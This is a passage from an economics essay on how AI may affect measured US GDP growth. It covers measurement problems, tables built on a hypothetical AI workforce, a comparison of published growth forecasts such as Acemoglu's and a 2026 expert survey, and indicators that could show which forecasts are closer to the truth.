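Epoch AI estimates that this omission has lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. That is substantial, since the latest quarterly growth figure was only 1.5 percent. If Nvidia's profits keep growing at their recent pace, the error could approach 2 percentage points a year by the end of 2028. If profits stayed high but stopped growing, growth figures would be about right again and only the level of GDP would be too low. The correction also concerns chip design, so it isn't evidence that the agents running on the chips have made anyone else more productive.

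The agents' own output is harder to measure. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) quotes an estimate by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality. If statisticians counted all of this as final output, it would be about 0.9 percent of GDP. A 27-fold increase would then add 22 percentage points to GDP growth in a single year if valued at the old prices, but less than 1 point at the new, much lower prices. Official statistics average the two approaches, so whether they show a growth explosion could depend partly on how statisticians adjust for the quality of an AI model's answers.

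### What small effects can show

Most of the AI workers in the running example don't exist yet, so their effect so far should have been small. The next table shows the size of that effect, assuming that half of the 42 million effective workers serve American customers, σ is 0.5, nobody changes jobs, and chips are used from the year they ship.

| End of year | Share of the AI workforce in place | Addition to US knowledge work | Gain in US output | Added to that year's growth |
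|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% | 2% | 0.7% | – |
| 2026 | 36% | 8% | 2.4% | 1.7 points |
| 2027 | 100% | 21% | 6.1% | 3.7 points |

A gain of 0.7 percent by the end of 2025 would be almost impossible to find in data where two measures of productivity growth differ by 1.6 percentage points. Failing to find it is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of a workforce ten times as large.

The prediction for 2026 is easier to test. If complete figures for 2026 and 2027 show no acceleration, an agent's hour is worth less than half of a person's, less than 20 percent of computing power is used for paid work, or the statistics don't capture the output. The weak first quarter and the Fed's June review suggest the running example's estimate is too high for 2026, though chips that shipped late in the year could hardly have affected either. Even a clear shortfall wouldn't rule out large effects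 later, because better models could raise the value of every agent's hour at once.

### Forecasts and what they assume

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces the range of forecasts to three questions: which jobs AI can automate, how much friction limits it, and whether it can automate innovation. Daron Acemoglu of MIT gave the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated the productivity gain over ten years as labor's share of costs × tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labor costs:

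0.57 × 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 = 0.0071

This is 0.71 percent in total, or 0.07 percentage points a year. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his corresponding estimate for GDP as a gain of 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

Korinek and colleagues' shortcut for their middle scenario has the same form, but larger inputs raise the result to 3.2 percent by 2030. Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of early models and costs. The 23 percent is probably the most outdated, because it depends on the price of AI, which has since fallen about tenfold a year.

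Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times his figure. When they compared AI with the spread of computers and electricity, they got 0.8 to 1.3 points. In 2025 the OECD estimated 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries highly exposed to AI, such as the US. Inference Magazine's growth model gave 3 to 9 points, though bottlenecks probably put the figure near the lower end.

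*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public. The median economist, AI expert and forecaster each expected US growth of about 2.5 percent a year through 2029.

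Respondents also considered a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people and at least as cheaply and reliably. Economists gave it a 14 percent chance on average. In that scenario, the median economist forecast growth of 3.5 percent for the late 2040s, the median forecaster 4.0 percent and the median AI expert 5.3 percent. AI experts' combined forecasts implied at least a 10 percent chance of growth of 10 percent or more.

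The table converts these forecasts into levels, with estimates of AI's extra contribution added to normal growth of 2 percent. Most of the forecasts weren't meant to cover 15 years, so the last column is only for comparison.

| Forecast | Growth, percent a year | Output after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2.0 | 1.35 |
| Acemoglu | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2.7–3.3 | 1.5–1.6 |
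| Economists, rapid scenario | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5 | 1.8–2.1 |
| AI experts, rapid scenario | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Inference Magazine | 5–11 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation within 20 years | 18 | 12 |
| GATE, default settings | 30 | 51 |

Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, whereas Cunningham has argued that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

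The economists' forecast of 3.5 percent growth is hard to reconcile with the scenario they were given. In Jones and Tonetti's model, with σ at 0.3, growth of 3.5 percent requires machines to take over only about 2 to 2.5 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 1.7 percent in the past. That could be right only if firms take decades to use what AI can do. Many of the economists expected such a delay, citing the slow spread of electricity, cars and personal computers. They also cited an aging population and shortages of energy and chips. Their forecast therefore depends mostly on slow adoption, and they made it before most of 2026's progress in AI.

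### Observations that would separate the views

Several measurements could show which view is closer to the truth before GDP does:

- **Spending on tasks AI can't do.** A shift of spending toward these tasks during an AI boom would point to weak links, and a shift away from them to faster growth.
- **Chip rents.** High rents while capacity more than doubles each year would mean that customers keep finding valuable work for agents. High rents with little new capacity may only reflect the memory shortage, and falling rents with idle chips would point to a glut.
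- **Construction time.** The time from order to operation for power plants and chip factories would show how much delays are slowing the reinvestment loop.
- **Productivity by industry.** Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI. Later gains in construction and care would be stronger evidence of economy-wide automation.
- **Depth of adoption.** The number of workflows that firms hand over completely is more informative than the share of firms that use AI at all. It should rise quickly if integration costs are falling.
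- **Long-term interest rates.** People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and firms that expect a boom want to borrow, so widespread belief in explosive growth should push up interest rates after inflation. This would measure investors' expectations, which could be wrong.
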